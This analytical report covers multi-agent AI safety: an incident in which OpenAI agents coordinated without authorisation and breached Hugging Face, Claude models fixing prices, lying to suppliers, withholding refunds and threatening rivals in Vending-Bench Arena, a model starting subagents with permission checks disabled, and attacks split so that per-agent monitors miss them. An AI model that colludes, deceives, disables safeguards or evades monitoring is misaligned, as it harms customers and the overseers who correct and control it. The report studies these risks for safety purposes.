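Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, where the developer or tester had switched off some of the usual protections. They are good evidence that agents can form groups unprompted, but they do not show how often this would happen among agents doing office work.

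### A campaign that people organised

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the campaign into smaller tasks, and Claude subagents then carried them out.

Anderson groups this campaign with the other two incidents because interaction between agents was important in all three. But a person had set up the Claude agents to work together, so the campaign is not evidence that agents seek one another out or adopt one another's goals. It is more like the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which a person divided a harmful job between two models.

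The distinction affects what a developer can do. If agents coordinate unprompted, the developer can try to change how they respond to one another and limit where they can interact. Neither measure would do much against a human organiser, because the agents are following their user's instructions through channels they are supposed to use. In that case, the developer has to recognise the combined purpose of the agents' separate tasks.

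OpenAI predicts that attackers will deliberately assemble groups of agents like the one that formed by accident in July, and use them for more sophisticated attacks.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI had worked with interacting models before July 2026, for example in research on prover-verifier games that the 2024 survey classified under human feedback. It also trained and sold systems in which agents delegate to subagents. Its 26 August documents add three kinds of work, the largest of which is incident analysis.

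Besides the rise in serious unauthorised communication, OpenAI found in its analysis that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they reasoned. These findings are useful for understanding how a group forms, but they come from the history of very few models, and OpenAI made them while looking for the causes of one event.

The new safeguards mostly apply to individual agents or to the computers they run on. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended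 for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company improved the monitors with this incident in mind and accepts that the next one may look different. It also plans a new response protocol in which unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs would be one trigger for escalation. Such a rule might have changed the decision in June to let the test continue.

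Research on group behaviour itself is the smallest part of this work. OpenAI said in August that it was building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and would expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents. It reported no results from either at the time.

Teaching agents to distrust instructions would solve only part of the problem. An agent can ignore every order on a message board and still use the stolen credentials it finds there, and most of the agents in the table above were looking for information. Such training could also lead agents to ignore each other's vetoes, because the agent that vetoed the email had no more authority than the one that posted "GO". Anderson also sees a risk that agents trained to resist one another's influence will hold on to their current goals more tightly, which could make them harder for people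 to correct.

OpenAI has also built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That is a large improvement for one agent, but it may not be enough for a group in which one agent's discovery can spread to all the others. If the chance that an agent breaks out and tells the others falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents does so is still 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Copies of one model do not act independently, so the true figure could be lower, but if one broke out, others would be more likely to do the same.

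## Do developers test groups of agents before releasing a model?

Anthropic tests groups of Claude agents before it releases a model, but the group tests in its system cards mostly measure how well the agents work together, not whether they collude, deceive one another or fight over resources. The main exception is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market from the start-up Andon Labs, in which several Claude models have colluded to fix prices. There is much less evidence about other developers.

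### Which system cards include groups of agents?

Anthropic has reported several tests of groups of agents. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section on multi-agent search. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, while the best single agent scored 83.73%. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, covers groups of agents on BrowseComp and on a programming test called ProgramBench. Anderson overlooked these tests in August 2026 when writing that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

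After Anderson wrote, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again included ProgramBench with several agents. But system cards list all these tests under capabilities, so Anderson is still right about the larger point that they contain very little on how groups of agents misbehave.

His claim also implies that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no multi-agent tests of their own in their cards. He missed several of Anthropic's, so his claim is weak evidence about the others, whose cards may also contain performance tests that are easy to overlook. OpenAI said in August that it would "expand" its evaluations for interactions between agents, which suggests it already had some. Andon Labs has run models from OpenAI and Google in its market, but that doesn't show whether either company tested them in groups before release.

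### What the Opus 5 tests measure

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes tests of groups of agents in two arrangements. Every agent in both was a copy of Opus 5, so the tests did not cover groups that include other models.

In the first setup, five or ten agents worked on the same task at once. All of them saw the full task and could message one another, and one led the team and submitted the answer. In the second, a lead agent could start as many subagents as it wanted. A subagent saw only the lead's instructions, not the original task, but it could message any other agent.

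On BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. Teams of five and ten finished 5.6 and 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget, so doubling the team saved little extra time. On 166 ProgramBench tasks, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, a team of five reached an average score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. In both tests, the teams used more tokens to work faster.

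Anthropic measured score, time, tokens and cost. These results help a customer decide whether a team of agents is worth paying for, but they don't show whether an agent misreported its progress to the lead or ignored another agent's warning. The second arrangement would be a good place to look for such problems, because a subagent that can't see the original task may not notice that its part serves a harmful purpose, as happened in the business teams that Shen and colleagues studied.

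Such a check might take little effort. The agents exchange messages as they work, and Anthropic already had a Claude model scan the BrowseComp runs for leaked answers. Claude could scan the same kind of record for false reports and ignored objections. The tasks are harmless, so the check would reveal little about how agents respond to an unethical plan, but it would measure how honestly they work together.

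### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Arena is the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark in which one agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and handles refund requests. Its score is its bank balance at the end. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, adds that some suppliers try to cheat the agent and that the agent's instructions emphasise maximising profit.

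Arena puts several such businesses in the same place. The agents can cooperate by emailing one another, trading goods and sending money, but each is scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the competitors in a round on 24 July 2026 were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

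Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one deal from a contest between the same three models. Each was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Undercutting pays at first, as in the earlier example of two sellers. At $2.15, each seller would make 65 cents a bottle on about a third of the sales. If Sol charged a cent less and every buyer chose the cheapest machine, Sol would make 64 cents a bottle on all of the sales.

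Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average over five single-player runs. Vending Times also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. The models played too little for these counts to establish how trustworthy each one is. The counts also don't measure harm to customers, because breaking a price-fixing deal may leave buyers better off.

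An agent's final balance doesn't show whether it ran its business honestly. Agents that form a cartel and stick to it will score higher, so someone has to review what the agents wrote and did. That is a lot of work when a single run of the solo version takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

### Cartels, lies and threats

Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in Arena in early 2026. Accounts differ on how many rivals joined. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a deal with one rival over bottled water. Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, describes a cartel with all three competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of the card, lists price collusion among the problems Anthropic itself reported.

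The model also cheated a supplier and a customer. According to Claude World, it told the supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was buying elsewhere, and got a 40% discount. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters".

Anderson quotes a description of Claude's conduct in Arena that also includes threats against rivals, and he links the behaviour to new training by Anthropic. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic doesn't mention cartels or threats in this explanation, which accompanies results from the single-player version.

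Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. When the model played alone, Andon Labs found no clear cases of the kind of misconduct it had reported in earlier models. But Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, with a final balance of $2,992 compared with $10,937 at the maximum effort setting, and $5,787 compared with $7,971 at the high setting. Anthropic says this was because Opus 4.8 was easier for scammers to fool and negotiated worse deals with other agents.

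In its post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports finding no deception but says Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. This contradicts Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour in Arena "disappeared" once Anthropic removed the training. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the training.

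Opus 4.8's reasons for declining to collude also call for caution. An agent that avoids a cartel because it expects a penalty may join one in a market where it expects none. Opus 4.8 wrote that raising prices with a rival was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often cited ethics and integrity. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also describes the model working out what punishments the simulation might contain.

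The improvement didn't last, either. Twelve days after Opus 4.8 came out, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. In July, Opus 5 earned the highest single-player balance on the leaderboard and broke the most agreements in Arena. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to improve business skills without the dishonesty, and these results suggest it had not fully succeeded by July.

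Arena's artificial setup could make the models behave worse than they would in ordinary use. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation, and a model that believes nobody will be hurt may lie more readily. The article also reports more pronounced misbehaviour in Arena than in the single-player version. Arena adds both rivals and a way to talk to them, so that comparison can't separate the effects of competition and communication. Andon Labs could separate them by running the same market with email between competitors switched off.

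### Whether the results affect a release

Anthropic does not formally include group tests in its published account of how it decides that a model is safe to release. It writes in the Opus 5 card that its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". It compares the results with thresholds for catastrophic risk, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research. A group of agents could contribute to any of these risks, but no threshold is specifically about what a group might do.

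Vending-Bench did affect training. Anthropic traced dishonest behaviour in Opus 4.7 to particular training, then changed how it trained Opus 4.8. This influence has become harder for outsiders to follow. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports a Vending-Bench result, but the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have no section on either version of the benchmark. The public can still learn about Opus 5's behaviour in Arena from Andon Labs.

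Real incidents have influenced the risk assessment more directly. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It released the model because it still considered the risk low. Anderson finds Anthropic's August risk report broadly reasonable about present risks, but thinks it underestimates the danger of many agents failing together in critical work.

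Internal monitoring can catch some problems that tests miss. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish a user's task. Such an agent can weaken other agents' safeguards even if its own remain in place.

### What a test of one agent can predict

Developers can assess some of the risks of agent groups by testing a single agent, including how readily it obeys other agents and how well it resists malicious text on a web page. For example, the non-profit Meridian Labs and AISI tested Opus 4.8 in simulated scenarios, and a light review found only one clear instance of seriously concerning behaviour related to AI safety measures. Anthropic reports that in that case the model was following instructions from another AI system.

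A test in which one scripted agent makes one harmful suggestion to a model can't show how far the behaviour would spread. Suppose the model adopts such a suggestion 2% of the time. If each agent that adopts it passes it on to 10 others, an average of 0.2 of them adopt it, and it soon stops spreading. If agents running the same model share a message board and each reaches 100 others, an average of two adopt it, and the number of new adopters doubles every round until few agents are left to persuade. The 2% rate might also rise as agents see that others have already adopted the suggestion, and the test would miss that too.

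A group can also lack a safety property that all its members have. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. To illustrate, suppose every agent stops when its operator tells it to, but also picks up any unfinished task it finds. Each agent passes a test of whether it will stop, but when the operator stops one of them in a group, another resumes its work.

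Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked each agent separately missed an attack split into innocent-looking parts. Giving every agent its own monitor wouldn't solve this unless something also compared the agents' actions.

The results for Opus 5 illustrate the gap. It was Anthropic's most aligned model so far on an automated audit, in which another AI system tests one model in many simulated situations. The card has the same date as the Arena round in which Opus 5 competed with Sol and Kimi K3. The two results are compatible because the audit covers a wide range of conduct, while Arena rewards only profit. But a customer planning to let Opus 5 negotiate with competitors would learn more from Arena.

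### Copies and strangers

Anthropic's group tests in the Opus 5 card are also limited because each agent interacts only with copies of itself. Copies tend to make similar choices, so they may cooperate easily on a shared task but still do badly with an agent that has different habits or is trying to cheat them.

Testing a model only with copies of itself can miss problems such as Opus 4.8's weakness against scammers. A market made up only of honest copies might run smoothly, since none of them would be running a scam. Tests with copies can also exaggerate problems. The copies may all choose the same tactic and flood the same queue, whereas a mixture of models might spread its requests out more.

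Testing every combination of models isn't practical. Ten models can form 220 different groups of three if a group can include copies of the same model. Testing each group five times would take 1,100 runs, and one run of the solo version of Vending-Bench uses 60 million to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed. A developer also can't normally test against a rival's unreleased model, and any of the ten models could change within weeks.

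Developers could instead test each new model with a varied sample of partners, including a few released models from other companies and some agents instructed to cheat. The Concordia contest similarly placed agents among strangers whose customs they had to work out. A sample wouldn't cover every encounter, but it could have exposed Opus 4.8's trouble with scammers, which a test with a team of cooperative copies would probably have missed.

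## What do co-authored reports and outside grants show about the labs' commitment?

A developer needs other organisations' agents to test how its own behave with agents it didn't build, so multi-agent safety suits joint work. Google DeepMind has the closest ties to outside groups in the field. Its researchers helped write the main report on multi-agent risks, and two of them sit on the board of the charity that published it. In June 2026 it also helped launch a research fund of up to $10 million. Anthropic has given up its seat on the same board, and OpenAI has only a slight connection to the charity.

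### Who wrote the main report?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the February 2025 report that distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, has 44 authors. Seven list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one lists Anthropic, one lists Meta AI and none lists OpenAI. The report groups the names into five clusters by approximate size of contribution, which is more informative than a count of names.

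| Cluster | Authors | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisers | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Major contributors | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minor contributors | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advisers | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven from DeepMind were therefore advisers. Among them, Georgios Piliouras advised on one section, and Iason Gabriel advised on the introduction and all the material on implications for safety, governance and ethics. The other two, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, were major contributors and led the section on conflict with Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Nobody from DeepMind is listed as leading the section on collusion or any of the seven sections on risk factors.

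Akbir Khan, the only author from Anthropic, contributed more than most of the others. He helped organise and edit the whole report and led the section on what multi-agent risks mean for AI safety research. But Hammond and colleagues put in brackets the affiliation where an author did most of the work, and Khan's bracketed affiliation is the Cooperative AI Foundation. His authorship is therefore evidence that Anthropic employed someone who had worked on the subject, but little evidence that it supported the work.

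Strauss and colleagues' method of dividing credit among a paper's authors gives a rough estimate of the labs' share of the report. If an author with two current affiliations counts as half for each, DeepMind receives 6/44 of the credit, or about 14%, and Anthropic about 1%. The method probably overstates DeepMind's contribution, because it gives an adviser who commented on one section as much credit as the lead author.

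Hammond and colleagues state that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's organisation. The seven DeepMind co-authors are still some evidence of commitment, since the company could have discouraged its staff from taking part in a report that calls these risks understudied. Their participation shows that several people at DeepMind cared about the subject, but not that the company had made it a priority.

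Affiliations can also change after a report is published. Matija Franklin is listed among the minor contributors as a researcher at University College London, so the count of seven leaves him out, but he later led DeepMind's paper on agent traps.

### Other joint work looks different under the same tests

The paper on the 2024 Concordia contest lists DeepMind researchers as more than a third of its main authors, and DeepMind also developed the simulation software. The foundation ran the contest, which drew 878 submissions from 197 participants. Only 15 submissions beat the organisers' best baseline agent. The foundation mainly wanted to build a community of researchers studying cooperation between language models, so DeepMind's contribution helped outsiders enter the field as well as producing results.

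Anthropic's clearest joint work is the *Mind Viruses* study, led by two researchers from its fellowship for outsiders. This is a stronger sign of support than Khan's place among 44 authors, because Anthropic backed the people who did most of the work.

Counting authors can also understate a lab's contribution. It gives OpenAI no credit for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although the investigators could not have written their report without the transcripts they received at OpenAI. Such access may help outside researchers more than a co-author would, but OpenAI had an incident to explain and gave the access after the harm was done.

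### Who sits on the foundation's board?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, is a British charity that funds research and trains new researchers. At the end of 2024 its trustees included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, who chaired the board. According to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025, within weeks of the report by Hammond and colleagues, though the timing alone doesn't show why he left. Dafoe stepped down as chair in May 2025 but remained a trustee.

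Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had advised on the report, took over from Dafoe as chair. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) still describes her in that role in September 2026.

DeepMind has since gained a second seat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, Norman and Hammond (2025) announced in October that Graepel, a specialist in multi-agent learning who had recently returned to DeepMind, was joining. By May 2026 the foundation's website listed six trustees: Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield, Clifton, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. None is from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Charity Commission's official register, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, lists only five, without Graepel, but charities update their own entries, so this one may be out of date.

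The labs also have looser ties to the foundation. Three of the seven advisers listed on its website work at DeepMind, and one, Noam Brown, works at OpenAI. Khan is an affiliate.

Trustees have real authority because the board sets the foundation's strategy and makes the final decision on any grant above £50,000. The board also oversaw work that could create obligations for the trustees' own employers. In 2024 the foundation helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and argued for including multi-agent risks. The foundation reports that later drafts adopted most of its additions to the list of risks. Having Amodei and Dafoe on the board didn't prevent this work, though that doesn't show what either man thought of it.

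A trustee's seat costs a company little, however. Trustees are volunteers, and the foundation's money came from elsewhere. In 2024, a $3 million payment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder where Clifton now works, made up nearly all of the foundation's income of about £2.4 million.

Board seats have also been a poor guide to what the labs produce. Anthropic published its broadest experiments on groups of agents 17 months after Amodei left the board, while DeepMind, whose presence on the board has grown, has mostly published proposals. The same few people also account for many of the connections. Leibo, for example, co-wrote the 2025 report and several DeepMind papers, advises the foundation, and contributed to the Concordia work. Treating each of these as a separate sign of DeepMind's commitment would count one researcher's interests several times.

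### What the $10 million call would pay for

The funding call is more than a personal connection because it commits Google DeepMind by name. The company announced it on 11 June 2026 with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic research funder) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports it. The partners offer up to $10 million in two tiers, according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Tier 1 grants, of up to $300,000, fund pilot studies and other exploratory or narrowly focused projects. Tier 2 grants, of $300,000 to $1 million, fund more ambitious or collaborative ones. Projects last one or two years.

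The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 at the Tier 1 limit. Researchers can apply in four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic environments that other researchers can reproduce, such as virtual marketplaces or a workflow that crosses several organisations.
- The science of agent networks: how abilities emerge in a group, how networks of agents fail, and how to detect dangerous properties of a whole population.
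- Agent infrastructure: attempts to break the systems that agents from different platforms would use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments.
- Oversight and control: ways to monitor agents already in use and to limit the harm they do collectively.

Much of this matches DeepMind's proposals for supervised markets of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation names DeepMind's patchwork AGI paper as one of three inspirations for the call. The others are the report by Hammond and colleagues and Scaling Trust, an ARIA research programme that aims to let agents make secure contracts with one another without an intermediary. DeepMind has therefore helped set the agenda and offered to pay for research.

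The call concentrates on settings where agents act for different people or organizations. A project on how shopping agents from rival companies could flood a seller with orders would fit easily, but a study of whether one company's subagents report honestly to their orchestrator would fit less well, even if its methods might be useful elsewhere. The most serious multi-agent incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face that began a month after the call opened, is outside the call's main focus because the agents all belonged to OpenAI.

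That focus is defensible, since no single company controls its competitors' agents. But it means the call does little to relieve the labs of responsibility for their own groups of agents.

Universities and non-profits may lead projects, and companies may join only as partners. Applicants must also show what the funders call "philanthropic fit", meaning that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem because of some failure of markets, incentives or coordination. Schmidt Sciences manages the call and typically makes its awards as one-year gifts, with later payments depending on progress. It usually claims no ownership of the results. A project's funding partner may add its own conditions, so a grant from DeepMind could come with different terms.

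Google DeepMind expects the funders to announce the awards in autumn 2026. News searches in early October found no list of recipients. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor the foundation's gives each funder's share, so DeepMind could be providing most of the money or only a small part of it. The source of Google's share also matters, because a charitable gift from the parent company through Google.org, unlike money from DeepMind's research budget, would not require the lab to give up anything else.

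### Is money the main shortage?

The $10 million call is large for this field. It is roughly 12 times the £657,000 the foundation awarded in new grants in 2024, although recipients may spend it over two years.

The foundation's experience suggests that money isn't the only constraint. It received just over 350 applications in 2024 and funded three, with decisions on two more pending. It ended the year with about £2.7 million in cash, against a minimum reserve of about £150,000, so it could have afforded more grants. Afterwards it made its guidelines more specific and added a separate track for early-career researchers, in the hope of funding more and better projects. Its first PhD fellowship had a similar problem on a smaller scale, as the foundation judged 30% of the 150 applications to be relevant and of high quality in the first round.

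If few outside researchers can do good work on multi-agent safety, a lab cannot easily replace its own staff's effort with grants. Some of the most experienced people already work at DeepMind. But a larger and better-known call for proposals may attract researchers from economics, security or network science who had never considered applying to a small charity. The awards will give some indication of whether it has, especially if the funders publish how many proposals they received and how much of the $10 million they spent.

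### Commitment, or work left to others?

Read charitably, the grants show that DeepMind takes the problem seriously and recognises its own limits. The company writes that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone", which is plausible when agents act for different people or organisations. Competitors are more likely to use a test of how their agents interact if none of them controls it. A university can also publish a result that embarrasses one of the companies, which DeepMind might find awkward to do. DeepMind has also published its own papers on the subject, so the grants don't simply replace internal work.

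The philanthropic fit test supports a less charitable reading. The call pays for problems that the funders think companies are unlikely to solve, yet one funder belongs to a company that could put its own researchers on them. Even the whole $10 million would be a small expense for Google. The grants also last two years at most, while a permanent team would keep working as models change.

Some of the work is hard to outsource, however large the grant. An outside group can invent a method for monitoring thousands of agents, but only the company or platform that runs them can apply it to real traffic. The call's guidelines do not promise access to Google's unreleased models or to records of how its agents behave in use. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on records of this kind.

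DeepMind looks better when compared with the other labs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is a partner in the call. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is about a fifth of the fund's total. Some of the money may reach research on interacting agents, because the fund covers game theory and economics, but it is a general alignment fund and OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects receive money. OpenAI's stated reason for supporting outsiders, that they can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", fits both readings.

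Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announces awards from a joint AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. At least one of them is working on oversight for networks of agents. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore indirectly support some work on multi-agent risk, but on a much smaller scale than the June call.

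On balance, the call is good evidence that DeepMind no longer overlooks multi-agent safety, but weak evidence about how much of the work it will do itself. DeepMind's behaviour after the awards will be more informative than the size of the fund. For example, if grantees build a realistic market for testing agents, DeepMind could run its Gemini models in it before release and publish the results, which would make the outside research part of its own safety practice. If no lab uses the testbeds that grantees build, the less charitable reading of the call will look right.

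## Would the 2024 counting rules still give zero today?

No, because at least one Google DeepMind paper from December 2025 meets the 2024 survey's rules, and an Anthropic paper from April 2026 very probably does too. But two papers are still a small share of the three labs' safety publications, and a looser rule would raise the number of papers much more than the share.

This illustrative recount checks whether selected works from 2025 and 2026, all already known to deal with interacting agents, would have qualified under the 2024 rules. It may miss multi-agent papers that a full survey would find by searching the labs' websites and arXiv afresh and sorting every safety paper.

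### The rules applied to named works

To count as multi-agent safety research, a paper had to be about safe AI development and fit that category better than any other. It also had to either be linked from a lab's website or have both a first author at a lab and a safety term in its title. Delaney and colleagues left out research that companies share publicly in other forms, and they call this "potentially a significant limitation".

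*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case. It discusses the patchwork AGI hypothesis and was written entirely at DeepMind.

| Work | Result | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* | Counts | DeepMind first author, "safety" in the title, multi-agent subject |
| Shen and colleagues, on teams of Claude agents | Very probably counts | Anthropic first author, "aligned" in the title |
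| Tomašev and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies* | Unclear | No safety term in the title, so it needs a link from DeepMind's website |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, *Mind Viruses* | Unclear | Whether a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme counts as being at Anthropic |
| OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack | Unclear | Whether an incident report is a paper, and which category fits it best |
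| Anthropic's August 2026 experiments | Fails | A web post, not a paper |
| Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Fails | First author outside the labs |
| Smith and colleagues, on the Concordia contest | Fails | First author outside the labs |
| Willis and colleagues, on groups of up to 256 agents | Fails | First author outside the labs |
| Weis and colleagues, on learned cooperation | Fails | The Google team is separate from DeepMind |
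| Franklin and colleagues, *AI Agent Traps* | Fails | Robustness is a better fit, since only one of six classes of trap targets interactions |

*Distributional AGI Safety* fits the survey's definition of multi-agent safety, because the markets it designs for agents are meant to reduce risks from interactions between AI systems. Its keywords also include both "safety" and "multi-agent". The case for leaving it out is that much of the paper is about designing these markets, which could be considered work on the environment AI systems operate in, and the survey excluded such work. The verdict assumes that "safety" was one of the search terms, which is hard to doubt in a search for safety papers.

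The verdict on Shen and colleagues' paper is slightly less certain because "aligned" may not have matched a search term, though a link from Anthropic's website would make up for that. The paper's subject, how teams of agents behave compared with single agents, fits well.

*Virtual Agent Economies* has the same lead author as *Distributional AGI Safety* and makes closely related proposals, but its title has no safety term, so it could be counted only through a link, which a single blog post could supply. Even then, someone would have to decide whether a paper on the economics of agents is about safe AI development. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page is not a complete guide, since it offers "a selection" of 269 items on all subjects, and none of the eight newest titles mentions interacting agents.

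The survey could count one of these two papers and miss the other because of a single word, so some of the apparent change since 2024 may reflect a change in how DeepMind's researchers label their work.

A link would help the report by Hammond and colleagues less than it would help *Virtual Agent Economies*, which already has a DeepMind first author and only has to be found. The Hammond report has an outside lead author, so a company would have to publish it on its own website for it to count, and a mention in a funding announcement should not be enough.

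The 2024 rules would exclude Anthropic's August study only because it isn't presented as a paper. The survey let each company decide what counts as a paper, so the study would probably have qualified if Anthropic had called it one. The count therefore leaves out the study, which is the broadest set of experiments on groups of commercial agents, but includes a DeepMind proposal with no experiments. Stein-Perlman criticizes paper counts more generally for ignoring quality and sometimes missing "valuable non-paper research artifacts".

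OpenAI's document is harder to classify. The company calls it a technical report, and researchers cite some AI developers' technical reports as papers, so it may qualify. Even if it does, multi-agent safety might not be the best category. The agents' unauthorised cooperation is central to the incident, but the safeguards OpenAI describes mostly monitor and contain models, which would fit under controlling untrusted AIs.

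The selection therefore contains one paper that counts and another that very probably does. Deciding every unclear case in the labs' favor would bring the total to five.

### From a count to a share

No sound total exists for the safety papers the labs published in the 21 months from January 2025 to September 2026, so a share for that period can't be calculated. The total of 80 papers covers the 31 months from January 2022 to July 2024. One paper would be 1.25% of that total, two would be 2.5% and four would be 5%.

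Three older or partial counts give a rough idea of its size:

- At the 2024 survey's pace, the labs would have published about 54 papers in 21 months.
- Arb Research's review of 2025 lists 48 outputs from the three labs. At that pace, there would be 84 in 21 months, although the lists are incomplete and an output need not be a paper.
- Strauss and colleagues found 383 company papers on safety and reliability in 63 months, which comes to about 128 in 21 months. However, they included Meta and Microsoft, and they counted research on products already in use.

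Each figure assumes a steady pace, which is doubtful because the labs have grown and the fall in publishing that Strauss and colleagues noticed in 2024 may have continued. Arb Research adds that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can write a paper about.

The labs' research pages don't solve the problem, because the count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers all subjects, as do the 36 items that DeepMind's index has gained since. Finke, who made the count, thinks its biggest fault is that it counts every output equally, so a blog post that took two people a week would count as much as a year of experiments.

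A range of 50 to 200 safety papers for the 21 months seems reasonable. The low end is close to the pace of 2022 to 2024. The high end is a guess that allows for the labs having published more than twice as many papers as Arb Research's lists suggest.

| Multi-agent papers | Share of 50 | Share of 80 | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 8% | 5% | 2% |
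| 5 | 10% | 6.25% | 2.5% |

Two papers would make up between 1% and 4% of the total. The share would reach 10% only if all the unclear works qualified and the labs were publishing safety papers more slowly than before. That is unlikely, though multi-agent papers missing from the selection would also raise the share.

Even 4% would leave the subject far behind the 2024 survey's two largest categories, human feedback at 39% and interpretability at 24%.

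### A rule that admits posts and co-authors

The strict rules exclude Anthropic's main experiments and the field's main report. A broader rule could admit web posts, incident reports, and any paper with at least one author at a lab. It would still need to require research on harms from interactions between AI systems. Otherwise, Google DeepMind's June 2026 post about investing in multi-agent safety research would count, although it announces funding and reports no findings.

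Eight works in the selection meet this rule. They are the five that count or might count under the strict rules, plus Anthropic's August study, the report by Hammond and colleagues, and the experiments by Willis and colleagues. Three more are borderline because of their subject. The Concordia contest is closer to cooperative AI, *AI Agent Traps* is mostly about attacks on single agents, and Anthropic's Project Deal found unequal bargains but no clear multi-agent failure.

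| Rule | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Works in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
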